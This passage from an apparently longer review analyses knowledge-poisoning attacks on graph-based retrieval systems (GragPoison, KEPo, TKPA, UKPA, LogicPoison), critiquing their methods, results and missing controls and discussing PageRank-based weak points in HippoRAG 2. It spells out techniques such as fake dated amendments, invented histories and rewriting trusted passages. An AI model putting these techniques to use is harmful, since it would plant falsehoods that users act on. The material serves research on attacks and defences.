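| Reason for the change | 5.6 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 23.5 | 11.6 |
| Denial of the old relation | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Similar replacement | 6.9 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

The date matters most on average, but it has little effect in medicine. That may be because many of the medical relations, such as which symptoms a disease causes, don't normally change over time. Malware does change, so an update to Stuxnet sounds plausible.

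Liang and colleagues suggest that a date after the model's training ended makes the model rely less on what it learned. A simpler explanation is that the date removes the contradiction. Stuxnet could have used one technique first and another later, so the two texts are compatible and the model can answer from the newer one. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Other experiments show that dates can change a model's answer when it has no memorized answer to draw on. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), Oh, Jwa and colleagues gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. One pair listed an ice hockey player's former and current teams. Each version had its true revision date and a collection date, which records only when someone fetched the page. Swapping the two collection dates lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4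 points in five open models. With invented facts, accuracy fell by over 90 points.

In the main test, the models tended to choose the version whose collection date matched the day the question asked about over the one dated a day later, so they weren't simply preferring the later date. Losses were still 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date.

Newer models handled these dates much better. Oh and colleagues found only small effects on the Wikipedia questions with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But their test supplied correct revision dates, which a model could use to find the current version. A GragPoison text contains its own false date, and the system may have no reliable date to check it against, so a model could interpret every date correctly and still accept the false update.

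Dates also affect how models rank passages by relevance. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added artificial publication dates to passages and had seven models rank them. All seven ranked apparently newer passages higher, and some passages moved by as many as 95 places. The effect was weaker in larger models. The models were from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different now.

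A model's answer also depends on where a claim comes from and how often it appears. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. GragPoison plants three versions of each false relation, so repetition may make the model more likely to accept it.

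An attacker can write all these signals into a document. Genuine corrections also have later dates and often explain what changed, so ignoring the signals isn't a good solution. The text alone may not be enough for a model to distinguish a real update from a false one.

### False amendments to building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested false updates by adding three invented 2026 amendments to a LightRAG system for UK building rules. The system answered each affected question six times, and all 18 answers repeated the false value and said that the amendment had replaced the original rule. One amendment changed the minimum width of an escape stair from 800 mm to 900 mm. A typical answer gave 800 mm as the 2019 figure and 900 mm as the current one.

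None of these answers counted as a successful attack under the thesis's main measure, which requires the answer to omit the true value, and the automatic scoring marked ten of them as correct. But a builder who followed these answers would still use the wrong figure. The test has no matching version without dates, so it doesn't show how much the claim of recency contributed, but 18 out of 18 is striking for a model in use in late 2026.

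The same thesis tested a version of GragPoison that claimed a different scope for a rule instead of a later date. This attack produced the attacker's value for 22 of 150 questions, compared with 33 for PoisonedRAG-style text. The author had predicted the opposite. Leaving out the date may explain part of the poor result, since the date was the most valuable part of Liang and colleagues' cover story. But the thesis used a collection, model and measure of success different from theirs, so comparing the results can't show how much the date mattered.

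### KEPo's invented history

An attacker using KEPo first asks the system the target question and records its answer. A language model then writes a short history with five parts: an earlier state of knowledge, a transition to the true fact, the fact itself, a transition away from it, and the false claim. The false claim has the latest date and cites an authoritative-sounding source.

*KEPo* gives the example of a question about how doctors diagnose rectal cancer. The planted text describes MRI and colonoscopy as standard, says that studies have found limitations in them, and then cites a report that favours other tests. Because the text mentions the true methods as well as the false ones, the extractor is likely to connect it to entities already in the graph.

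The paper justifies this design with conditional perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text Y is to a language model that has already read a text X:

p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

|Y| is the number of tokens in Y, and a lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Suppose the false claim has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, so the claim's perplexity is 10. The attacker then adds a 20-token transition before it. The paper assumes that the transition is more probable than the claim alone and makes the claim almost certain to follow. Under these assumptions, the combined text has a perplexity below the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

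The assumption of near certainty is generous, because a sentence about the limits of MRI could be followed by many different claims. GraphRAG also doesn't rank its material by perplexity, and the experiments measure attack success rather than perplexity. The links to existing entities explain more directly why the text ranks well.

The history seems to help. On questions about novels, KEPo succeeded against LightRAG's local search 63.3% of the time. The rate fell to 45.4% without the first transition, 46.5% without the second, and 36.6% without either. However, removing a transition also shortens the text, and success rose quickly with length up to about 100 words, so some of the drop may come from the shorter text.

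When there are several targets, the attacker can also link the texts planted for them. The method pairs texts whose false answers are similar, finds the entity with the most connections in each, and invents relations between those entities. These links are meant to create one large false community that ranks higher than several small ones. They raised the average success rate by only 0.9 to 1.8 points, depending on the system. Linking more than about five texts helped little more, and at eight the rate fell slightly, perhaps because the texts had less in common.

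### KEPo's results by system

*KEPo* compares the attacks using MuSiQue and the novels and medical guidelines from GraphRAG-Bench. A model judged an attack successful only if the answer supported the false claim without contradicting it elsewhere. The table shows the average success rate in percent. CorruptRAG refines PoisonedRAG and, like it, was designed for ordinary retrieval.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo | KEPo with linked texts |
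|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Plain RAG | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 |

KEPo has the highest average on every graph system, but all the attacks do about equally well on plain RAG. KEPo also leads when counting only the questions the system answered correctly before the attack. By that measure, KEPo without linked texts scores 63.1% on GraphRAG's local search and 58.8% on HippoRAG 2, while GragPoison scores 48.6% and 41.5%.

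HippoRAG 2 is vulnerable to KEPo even though it uses the graph only to rank passages. This design may help KEPo in one respect, because the answering model reads the whole false history instead of extracted fragments. The attack's success rate is 39.9% on the medical guidelines and over 72% on the other two sets.

The low rates for GraphRAG's global search call for more caution. To save money, the researchers used nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version that reads only the highest-ranked community summaries, so the results don't show how well Microsoft's own global search would resist the attack.

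The comparison with GragPoison probably isn't fair either. The original attack plants three texts for each false relation and five more to support it, but *KEPo* tests its own version of GragPoison with one text per target and doesn't explain how the supporting relations were fitted into that text. In this test, GragPoison did worse on average than CorruptRAG on every graph system, though CorruptRAG wasn't designed for graphs. That result is hard to reconcile with the large benefit Liang and colleagues found from supporting relations.

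Even so, the two attacks are close on MuSiQue. KEPo without linked texts succeeded 83.2% of the time against GraphRAG's local search, compared with 80.2% for GragPoison. On LightRAG, GragPoison was slightly ahead, at 76.3% to 75.1%. Liang and colleagues had reported 92.5% for GragPoison on MuSiQue with nano-GraphRAG, but they defined success more loosely. KEPo's large average lead therefore comes mainly from the novels and medical guidelines, and GragPoison might narrow it with its full set of texts.

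KEPo doesn't depend on a particular answering model. With LightRAG's local search on MuSiQue, it succeeded 71.5% to 76.1% of the time with models from Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta. The strongest was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models.

### Guessing the questions

Both attacks require the attacker to know or guess what users will ask. KEPo also requires access to the system to obtain its original answer, which is easy with a public chatbot but harder with a company's internal tool. GragPoison doesn't need that answer. *ShadowMerge* (2026) adapts GragPoison to the memory of AI agents, where the attacker can't add documents. The adapted version uses ordinary memory entries to plant one false relation and up to three supporting statements.

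Liang and colleagues made the relations easier to guess than they would be in practice. Their attacker didn't know the graph, but they told the attacker's model that the questions came from one and described the path from the named entity through a hidden one to the answer. Giving the attacker the actual relations raised success by only two to eight points, which suggests that GPT-4o inferred most of them well enough. Llama 3.1-8B made more mistakes, and success on the geography questions fell from 76.1% to 58.7%.

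The savings in text also depend on finding questions that share relations. The researchers used MuSiQue's labels for shared relations when they built that question set, and questions drawn from one small graph are likely to overlap anyway. At the reported averages, a planted relation and its support took about 416 tokens on MuSiQue, while PoisonedRAG used 148 tokens per question. GragPoison therefore uses less text only if each relation affects at least three questions on MuSiQue, or at least two on cyber-security.

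GragPoison saves less text when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer to each question, because every answer needs its own supporting text. In that test, it used 12% to 13% more text than PoisonedRAG on the MuSiQue and geography datasets, and 5% to 7% less on the other two.

A planted relation could still be worth the extra text, because it should also affect questions that the attacker didn't anticipate. Someone who planted a false technique for Stuxnet might mislead a user who asked which other malware works the same way. Liang and colleagues didn't measure this. They chose their untargeted test questions at random, so few may have depended on a poisoned relation.

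## Changing words in documents already in the collection

GragPoison and KEPo leave the true relation in the collection, where it competes with the false one. An attacker who can edit a document can remove the true relation instead. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* introduces two attacks of this kind. The targeted attack, TKPA, rewrites a few chunks so that the system gives a chosen wrong answer to one question. It succeeded 91.3% of the time on average. The universal attack, UKPA, alters pronouns and names so that the system no longer connects mentions of the same entity. It cut accuracy from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG.

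Both attacks were tested on single documents with 20 to 30 questions each. The paper doesn't compare two graphs built from the same unedited text, so it's unclear how much of the damage to the graph came from UKPA.

### How TKPA chooses what to rewrite

TKPA treats the graph as a network with weak points. A language model first picks a target entity from the question. The attacker then scores every community that contains this entity:

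(1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + T)

D is the entity's degree within the community, C is its betweenness centrality (how often the shortest path between two other nodes runs through it), and T is the length of the community's summary. The score is higher for communities where the entity is central and the summary is short, on the theory that a small edit there changes more of the text the model receives.

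Length matters much less than centrality because the score uses the logarithm of length. If D is a plain count of edges, an entity with nine edges, a betweenness of 0.5 and a 1,000-word summary scores 2.2. An entity with four edges, the same betweenness and a 100-word summary scores only 1.6, despite its shorter summary.

Within the best community, the attacker keeps only the target entity, its direct neighbours and the edges among them. The chunks behind these nodes and edges are the candidates for rewriting. Each gets a second score, a weighted sum of three signals scaled from 0 to 1:

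- the PageRank of the chunk's entity in this small subgraph (weight 0.5)
- the similarity between the chunk and the question (0.3)
- the emotional tone of the chunk, as rated by a language model (0.2)

Finally, GPT-4o rewrites the highest-scoring chunks, changing facts or tone while keeping the style. The false version enters the graph and the community summaries when the system next builds its index.

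This method conflicts with the paper's description of the attacker, who "has no access to the constructed graph", because degree, betweenness, PageRank, communities and summary lengths all come from a graph. The attacker could build a substitute by running the same software on a copy of the documents. This would be easy for a single Wikipedia page, but in a larger collection the attacker would need the other documents too. The substitute would also differ from the real graph, because extraction and clustering vary between runs. The paper doesn't describe a substitute graph or test whether scores from one graph work on another.

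### TKPA's results

The researchers tested TKPA on Microsoft's GraphRAG, using the novella *The Little Prince* and two long Wikipedia pages. They used GPT-4o to write questions that each require information from several sections, and people checked the questions. A language model judged whether each answer was the one the attacker wanted. Naive Swap, one of the two attacks used for comparison, inserts emotive words such as "excellent" without trying to keep the text coherent.

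| Document | TKPA success (%) | PoisonedRAG success (%) | Naive Swap success (%) | Words changed by TKPA (smallest edit) | Words changed by TKPA (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1 | 71.5 | 18.2 | 48 | 155 |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | 89.5 | 68.9 | 14.3 | 76 | 325 |
| Japanese asset price bubble | 91.2 | 70.8 | 15.8 | 113 | 334 |

The paper's summary of its contributions gives the 93.1% success rate together with a change of 48 words. That rate is the best result among the three documents, and 48 words is the smallest edit rather than the typical one.

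TKPA's edits are also a larger share of the text than the paper reports. The paper gives the length of *The Little Prince* as 94,496 words, but the book has only about 15,000, so that figure is probably a count of characters. The totals for the Wikipedia pages look like character counts too. If the edits were counted in words, the average edit changed about 1% of the book rather than the reported 0.16%, and nearly 5% of each Wikipedia page rather than 0.8%.

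TKPA also does not need less text than attacks that add documents. In tests by Liang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG and GragPoison each averaged at most 165 tokens per question. TKPA's averages are 155 to 334 words, and a word is usually slightly more than one token.

Most of TKPA's success comes from rewriting the first few chunks. Rewriting only the top-ranked chunk worked 55.8% of the time, rewriting two worked 81.3%, and rewriting three worked 91.2%, after which more edits added little. One likely reason a single edit works less often is that a long document repeats its important facts, so the true version remains elsewhere. Three chunks may also be a large share of the document. If the chunks were 1,200 tokens long, as in Liang and colleagues' tests, the page on the Japanese bubble would have only about ten.

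The researchers also varied the weights in the chunk score:

| Signals used | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| All three, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 91.2 |
| All three, weighted equally | 89.8 |
| PageRank only | 65.3 |
| Similarity to the question only | 58.2 |
| Tone only | 51.7 |

Combining the signals clearly helps, but the gain from giving PageRank more weight is too small to be meaningful, because with 25 questions a single answer changes the rate by four percentage points. The reported rates also don't quite fit the number of questions. A score of 27 out of 29 gives 93.1%, but no whole number of successes out of 20 to 30 gives 89.5% or 91.2%. The researchers may have averaged several runs, but they don't report doing so.

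The comparison leaves out a simpler attack, in which the attacker finds the sentences that state the answer and changes them without analysing a graph. PoisonedRAG only adds text, and Naive Swap doesn't try to state a false fact. The test also leaves out ordinary retrieval, which a rewritten passage could mislead just as well. The results therefore show that editing a few passages can control GraphRAG's answers, but not that the graph makes the system more vulnerable or that the attacker needs to analyse one.

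### How UKPA breaks the links between mentions

UKPA has no target question. It exploits the different ways a text refers to the same thing. A passage might introduce Alhandra by name and then say that "he" was born in Vila Franca de Xira. The extractor must link "he" to Alhandra before it can store the birthplace as a fact about him. If an attacker changed "he" to "the local man", the extractor might create a separate node for "the local man" and attach the birthplace to it. A search starting from Alhandra would then have no path to the town, even though a human reader would probably still understand the sentence.

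The attack has four steps:

1. A language model finds the words in each chunk that refer to the same entity.
2. It writes alternative versions of the chunk that weaken these connections, for example by replacing a pronoun with a vague phrase, changing the form of a name or reordering clauses. Each version must be fluent, keep the local meaning and stay close to the original wording.
3. The attacker extracts entities and relations from the original and from each version, and scores how much they differ.
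4. The highest-scoring version replaces the original chunk.

The paper attributes much of the damage to broken references between chunks. But GraphRAG extracts entities from each chunk separately and merges them across chunks only if they have the same name and type. A changed pronoun therefore matters mainly within its own chunk, while a changed name can do more harm because it can stop an entity from merging with its mentions in other chunks.

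The score in the third step has three parts:

0.25 × (entities that differ) + 0.25 × (relations that differ) + 0.5 × (1 − similarity in meaning)

An entity or relation counts as different if it appears in only one of the two extractions. Replacing "Alhandra" with "the local man" would therefore count twice, once for the entity that disappeared and once for the new one.

The last part of the formula contradicts the paper's explanation of it. The researchers want rewrites that stay close in meaning to the original, but 1 minus the similarity grows as the meaning changes. If the formula is a misprint, the attack may work as described. If the researchers used it as printed, UKPA favors rewrites that change the meaning, and some of the lost accuracy could come from altered facts instead of broken references. The effect also depends on whether the first two parts are scaled, which the paper doesn't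 specify. If they are plain counts, they would usually outweigh the third part, which is small for two similar texts.

Another weakness of the score is that extracting the same chunk twice can produce different entities, so even an unchanged chunk could score above zero. UKPA chooses the highest-scoring version, so it may sometimes pick one whose extraction happened to vary rather than one whose wording does lasting damage.

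### UKPA's effect on answers

The researchers tested UKPA on *The Little Prince*, changing 32 words, and on the Wikipedia page about the Russo-Ukrainian War, changing 60. They compared it with an attack that replaces words with synonyms and ignores references. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| System | No attack (%) | Synonym replacement (%) | UKPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | 95 | 85 | 50 |
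| LightRAG | 90 | 85 | 45 |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which fits a test of 20 questions. If that was the number, UKPA would have made each system answer nine fewer questions correctly. The paper gives one accuracy figure per system although it used two documents, so it is unclear whether the attack worked equally well on both. It also doesn't separate wrong answers from cases where the system said it found nothing. This matters because users may act on a wrong answer but can look elsewhere if they are told nothing was found.

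As with TKPA, the weights made little difference. Accuracy fell to 50% with the chosen weights and 55% with equal weights, a difference of one answer. Using only one part of the score left accuracy at 70% to 75%. Allowing larger edits made the text less natural without lowering accuracy further.

### The missing control

As further evidence, the paper reports that UKPA almost completely rewrote the graph. In the next table, edge overlap is the number of edges found in both the clean and the attacked graph, divided by the number found in either.

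| Graph | Nodes before and after | Edges before and after | Original nodes kept (%) | Original edges kept (%) | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, war page | 347, 327 | 379, 390 | 56.5 | 27.7 | 0.16 |
| GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104, 97 | 119, 121 | 57.7 | 35.3 | 0.21 |
| LightRAG, war page | 436, 405 | 388, 378 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 0.08 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163, 131 | 175, 167 | 39.3 | 23.4 | 0.14 |

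These figures compare one graph extracted from the original text with one extracted from the edited text. To attribute the difference to the edits, the researchers would also need to extract a second graph from the original text and measure how much it differs from the first. The paper doesn't report this control.

The variation could be large. GraphRAG's edge overlap of 0.21 on *The Little Prince* is about what Lairgi and colleagues found between repeated extractions of unchanged news paragraphs. They also required dates to match, so plain edges from two clean runs should overlap more than that. Still, a low overlap alone can't count as evidence of an attack.

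The size of the change also suggests extraction noise. On the war page, changing 60 words coincided with the loss of 151 of GraphRAG's 347 nodes and 274 of its 379 edges, or more than four edges per changed word. Renaming one well-connected entity could change many edges, but it is harder to see how changing 60 words could remove 151 nodes. And if UKPA mainly split entities into several nodes, as the paper claims, the number of nodes should have risen, but it fell in all four graphs.

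The loss of accuracy is better supported, because the synonym attack serves as a rough control. That attack also changed the text and required a new graph, but it lowered accuracy by only ten points on GraphRAG and five on LightRAG. If ordinary variation in extraction could lower accuracy by 45 points, the synonym attack would probably have caused a larger drop on at least one of the two systems. The control is imperfect, since the paper doesn't report how many words the synonym attack changed or how much it altered the graph.

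Even so, 20 questions and one new graph are too few to measure the effect precisely. Rajah tested two unrelated changes to indexing on 120 questions and got almost the same pattern from both. Scores fell by 16 to 21 points on questions about updated facts and rose by 18 on questions about users' preferences. Rajah concluded that 120 questions were too few to judge any change to indexing unless the index was rebuilt several times for each version.

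A better test of UKPA would be to build several graphs from the original text and several from the edited text, then check whether graphs from different groups differ more than graphs from the same group. Fixing the model's random seed might reduce the variation, but Amirmoshiri and colleagues found that their cloud service, Amazon Bedrock, didn't offer that option for the model they used.

The missing control matters less for TKPA. Random variation might remove a fact from the graph, but it would rarely produce the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. A test of TKPA could also avoid most of the variation by reusing the old extractions for every chunk the attacker didn't change. That wouldn't work for UKPA, which chooses a new version of every chunk.

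### Swapping one entity for another

LogicPoison, an attack presented at ACL 2026, replaces entities in the text with others of the same type to break the links that multi-hop reasoning depends on. In the footballer's passage, for example, an attacker could replace Vila Franca de Xira with Santarém, another Portuguese town. The extractor would then produce a well-formed triple that places Alhandra's birth in Santarém, and the search would go to the passage about Santarém and find the wrong district.

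Choosing a replacement word of the same type keeps the sentence plausible, as type matching does in GragPoison. But a swap also removes the true relation from that passage, so the false relation may not need supporting relations to outrank it.

Such a swap should do different damage from UKPA's edits, because it leads the search to the wrong place, whereas changing a pronoun can leave the search without a path. HippoRAG gives the model the original passages, which would help somewhat with a changed pronoun, because a person or a capable model can often still tell whom "the local man" refers to. The passages wouldn't help with a swapped town, because the text itself now names the wrong one.

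### What edits and additions require

Editing a document lets an attacker replace a true statement that added text would leave in the collection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* reports an attack that planted false relations in the building rules. Of 429 answers, 428 cited at least one planted passage, but only about 17% gave the attacker's value in place of the true one. The genuine rule was still in the collection. If the attacker had edited the rule itself, the model would probably have given the true value less often.

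Editing an existing document gives the attacker less of an advantage when other documents repeat the fact. TKPA's tests used one document at a time, so the attacker could change most or all of the relevant statements in three chunks. In a collection with a hundred articles about the financial crisis, the edited page would contradict the other ninety-nine. Its false statements would have to compete with theirs, as an added document's would, but without the supporting relations or false dates that GragPoison uses.

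UKPA also gets harder as the collection grows. It edits each chunk, so an attacker would need write access to most of the documents to damage the whole graph. An attacker who could edit only one page would mainly affect facts from that page. Adding a document doesn't require changing the existing ones, although the new document has to compete with them for a place in the results.

Unlike PoisonedRAG and *KEPo*'s attack, UKPA doesn't require the attacker to guess a question. It can therefore affect questions the attacker never considered, but the attacker can't choose what the system will answer. TKPA lets the attacker choose the answer, but it requires the question, the passages and something close to the real graph.

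An attacker's main obstacle to editing documents is getting access to them, except on public wikis. The researchers present their attacks as small changes to trusted sources such as Wikipedia. TKPA's average edit to the page on the financial crisis changed 325 words, which other editors could see in the page history. UKPA's edits are much smaller and less likely to attract attention.

Neither TKPA nor UKPA was tested on HippoRAG or HippoRAG 2. TKPA's first step depends on communities and summaries, which those systems don't have, though the rewritten passages could still mislead them. UKPA might do less harm because HippoRAG 2 links similar names with synonym edges and can find a passage through its full text as well as its phrases. HippoRAG 2's graphs are also much denser. *When to use Graphs in RAG* reports 523 nodes and 2,310 edges per 10,000 tokens for novels. At that rate, *The Little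 Prince* would produce about 1,000 nodes and 4,600 edges, compared with 104 and 119 in GraphRAG. If a search lost one connection, it could often follow others, but they would help only if they led to the right passage.

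## Shifting the graph ranking through links, stored data or the question

An attacker can shift a personalised PageRank ranking by changing the edges that the random walk follows or the nodes where it restarts. New links have little effect unless they start at nodes the walk already visits, but planted text can create such links just by naming those nodes. Two papers from October 2026 test more direct methods, tampering with the stored index and rewording the question. Both report large losses, though it is doubtful how far their results apply to HippoRAG 2.

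### One false passage in the five-node graph

In the five-node example, the seeds are Stanford and Alzheimer's. Thomas Südhof has an edge to both, B only to Stanford, and C only to Alzheimer's. Suppose an attacker adds a passage saying that an invented professor, M, studies Alzheimer's at Stanford, and the extractor gives M an edge to each seed. The following scores are an illustration calculated by hand, not experimental results.

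| Node | Clean graph | M added | M and one supporting node | M and five supporting nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Alzheimer's (each) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.312 |
| Thomas | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.081 | 0.039 |
| M | – | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.076 |
| B and C (each) | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.019 |

When M joins the graph, each seed divides the score it passes on among three neighbours instead of two. Thomas's score falls to 0.111, and M gets the same score because the two have the same links.

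The false passage still outranks the two true ones, because the first HippoRAG scores a passage by adding up the scores of its phrases. The false passage names M and both seeds, so it scores 0.778. Each true passage names Thomas and one seed, so it scores 0.444. M contributes little to this lead, since a passage that named only Stanford and Alzheimer's would score 0.667.

Ordinary retrieval would probably also rank the false passage first, because it matches the whole question. The graph helped with this question by combining two passages that each held half of the answer, but a single passage that states a complete false answer can be retrieved without the graph.

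The attacker can also add supporting nodes with links to M and both seeds. One node lowers M's score to 0.097 but lowers Thomas's to 0.081, and with five, M's score is almost twice Thomas's. GragPoison's supporting relations serve a similar purpose in GraphRAG, where every extra edge raises the false relation's rank. In this example, M's own score falls, and M pulls ahead only because Thomas's falls more.

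HippoRAG 2 ranks passages by their own PageRank scores, which makes the choice of seeds more important. The next table adds the false passage to the earlier version of the example that had four passage nodes. It again omits the seed weights HippoRAG 2 gives to passages.

| Phrase seeds (equal weights) | Each passage naming Thomas | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Alzheimer's | 0.034 | 0.061 |
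| Stanford, Alzheimer's, Thomas | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Stanford, Alzheimer's, Thomas, M | 0.040 | 0.063 |

Making Thomas a seed puts the true passages narrowly ahead. If M also becomes a seed, the false passage leads by more than half. HippoRAG 2 takes its phrase seeds from triples that resemble the question, and a passage written to answer the question should produce such triples.

### How far new links can move the scores

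There is a limit to how much an attacker can change the scores by changing one node's links. Let p and W be the old scores and link probabilities, and p′ and W′ the new ones. If the seeds stay the same, subtracting the old PageRank equation from the new one gives:

p′ − p = dWᵀ(p′ − p) + d(W′ − W)ᵀp′

Let D be the total change, found by adding up the size of every node's change. The first term on the right contributes at most dD, because following links only moves score around and d scales the result. Nielsen, in *How changing the structure of the web changes PageRank*, calls this property contractivity. In the second term, only the links of the altered node, u, differ. Its old and new link probabilities each add up to 1, so they differ by at most 2 in total, and the term contributes at most 2d × p′(u). Therefore D ≤ dD + 2d × p′(u), or:

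D ≤ 2d/(1 − d) × p′(u)

Swapping the old and new graphs in the argument gives the same limit with u's old score, so the smaller limit applies. If the attacker changes the links of several nodes, the limit uses the sum of their scores.

Changing links therefore matters most at nodes the walk already visits. With d = 0.5, the limit is twice the node's score. Rewiring B in the clean graph can change scores by at most 0.167 in total, while rewiring Stanford can change them by up to 0.667. Rewiring a node that the walk never reaches changes no scores. With d = 0.85, the limit would be 11.3 times the node's score, so HippoRAG's frequent restarts offer some protection against changed links. *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability* (Ng, Zheng and Jordan, 2001) gives conditions under which PageRank stays stable when links change, and examples of instability when they fail.

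The limit is often loose. Adding M changes the links of both seeds, which allows a total change of up to 1.33, but the actual change is 0.222. One reason is that a new link doesn't replace all the old ones. If a node has n equal links and gains one more, only 1/(n + 1) of the walkers leaving it take the new link, and the limit shrinks by the same factor. A single new link at a hub with 1,000 edges therefore changes little, even if the walk visits the hub often.

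A small change in scores can still change the ranking, because two passages with nearly equal scores can swap places. The limit also doesn't cover an attacker who changes the seeds. For such an attacker, the same method shows that the total change in scores is at most the total change in seed weights, whatever the value of d. Replacing every seed could change the scores by a total of as much as 2, the largest change possible.

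### Link spam and trusted seeds

Web search engines faced a similar problem long before graph-based retrieval. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes spammers who created many bogus pages that all linked to one target page, which raised its PageRank. M's supporting nodes are a small version of such a link farm.

TrustRank uses the same formula as personalised PageRank, but the walk restarts at pages that a human expert has judged reputable. Each page splits its trust among its links, and trust fades with distance from the reputable pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues justify the split by arguing that people who put hundreds of links on a page usually choose each one less carefully. In tests on 31 million sites crawled by the search engine AltaVista, fewer than 200 good seed sites were enough to filter spam from a significant part of the web.

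The method depends on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation: good pages seldom link to bad ones. A spammer can link to Stanford's website but can't make Stanford link back. Spammers therefore had to trick people into linking to them. Some posted links on unmoderated message boards. Others built "honey pots", sites that offered something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, along with hidden links to spam.

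HippoRAG's graph has no such isolation. Its walker can follow edges in both directions, so an attacker who plants a passage placing M at Stanford also gets a link to M from the well-visited Stanford node, without anyone's consent. HippoRAG also chooses its seeds for relevance to the question, and nobody vets them. Sharing TrustRank's formula therefore doesn't give HippoRAG the same resistance to spam.

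### Proving that a ranking will hold

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, later studied whether one can prove that no allowed change of links would alter a result. They considered models that use personalised PageRank to classify the nodes of a graph. They divided possible links into fixed ones, which the attacker can't change, and fragile ones, which the attacker can add or remove. A local budget limits the number of changes at each node, and a global budget limits the total. A node's classification is certifiably robust if the correct class still scores highest after the worst allowed changes.

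When only local budgets apply, their algorithm finds the exact worst case. In retrieval terms, suppose the walker earns a point for each visit to a false passage and loses one for each visit to a true passage. The algorithm calculates how many points a walker starting from each node would collect before the next restart. At every node, it then makes the allowed changes that raise this total most. It repeats both steps until no change raises the total further.

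Adding a global budget makes the problem much harder, because it then includes the link-building problem of finding the k links to a page that would raise its PageRank most. That problem has no known efficient exact solution. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead calculate a lower bound on the correct class's lead. A positive bound still proves robustness, but if the bound is negative, the prediction may or may not be robust.

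They also prove that, with only local budgets, the attacker's best changes don't depend on where the walk restarts. If this carried over to retrieval, the links that best promoted one passage over another would be the same for every question. An attacker could then prepare them without knowing what users will ask, though they would have little effect on questions whose walks rarely reach the changed nodes.

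The method doesn't fit HippoRAG 2 exactly. It assumes one-way edges that the attacker can change one at a time, whereas a planted passage adds several two-way edges at once, along with new nodes and seeds. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the algorithm to edges that differ in how hard they are to change. That would help model planted text, because naming an entity in a new document is easier than removing a relation from someone else's.

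### Weak points in HippoRAG 2

HippoRAG 2's design suggests four ways for planted text to influence the ranking. These are inferences from how the system works, and the available attack results don't measure them separately.

**Passage seeds.** Every inserted passage becomes a seed, and one that closely resembles the question gets about a twentieth of the weight of a strong phrase seed. A phrase seed divides only half of its score among its edges. If those edges have equal weights, the passage's own seed weight adds about as much as a link from a strong phrase seed with ten edges. Nodes in the MuSiQue graph average about 29 edges, so resembling the question would often help a planted passage more than a link from a phrase seed would. True passages that resemble the question get the same benefit.

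**Synonym edges.** A synonym edge can carry the walk from a true phrase to a similar planted one. An attacker can get such a link easily, but it is fairly weak. The MuSiQue graph has about 26 synonym edges per phrase, so one more would redirect only a small share of the walk. Using the exact name works better, because the planted passage is then linked to the true phrase's own node.

HippoRAG 2's triple filter checks whether triples are relevant, not whether they are true. The prompt that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues print gives the model only the question and the candidate triples, with no sources or dates. A false birthplace for Alhandra is just as relevant to a question about his birthplace as the true one. The model might recognise a false claim about a famous person, but the prompt contains no instruction to check for false claims.

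Repetition could also crowd out the true triple, since only five triples reach the filter. In one case from the paper, all five are slightly different wordings of the fact that Bank of America bought FleetBoston Financial. The system evidently doesn't remove near-duplicates, so a planted passage that stated a false relation in five ways might fill all five places. The repetition wouldn't give the false phrase a larger seed weight, because HippoRAG 2 averages the scores of the triples that contain it.

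In ordinary retrieval, a relevance check can fail against an attack designed to pass it. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tested attacks on systems with a reranker. In one set-up on Natural Questions, the paper's own attack succeeded 72.2% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the best earlier attack, a version of PoisonedRAG.

If the filter rejects every triple, HippoRAG 2 falls back on ordinary retrieval, and an attacker no longer has to get past the graph. In *KEPo*'s tests, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 84.2% of MuSiQue questions with plain RAG and 58.2% with HippoRAG 2. On medical guidelines, the rates were 72.2% and 20.8%. An attacker might therefore gain by planting triples that resemble the question but don't help to answer it, so that the filter returns an empty list.

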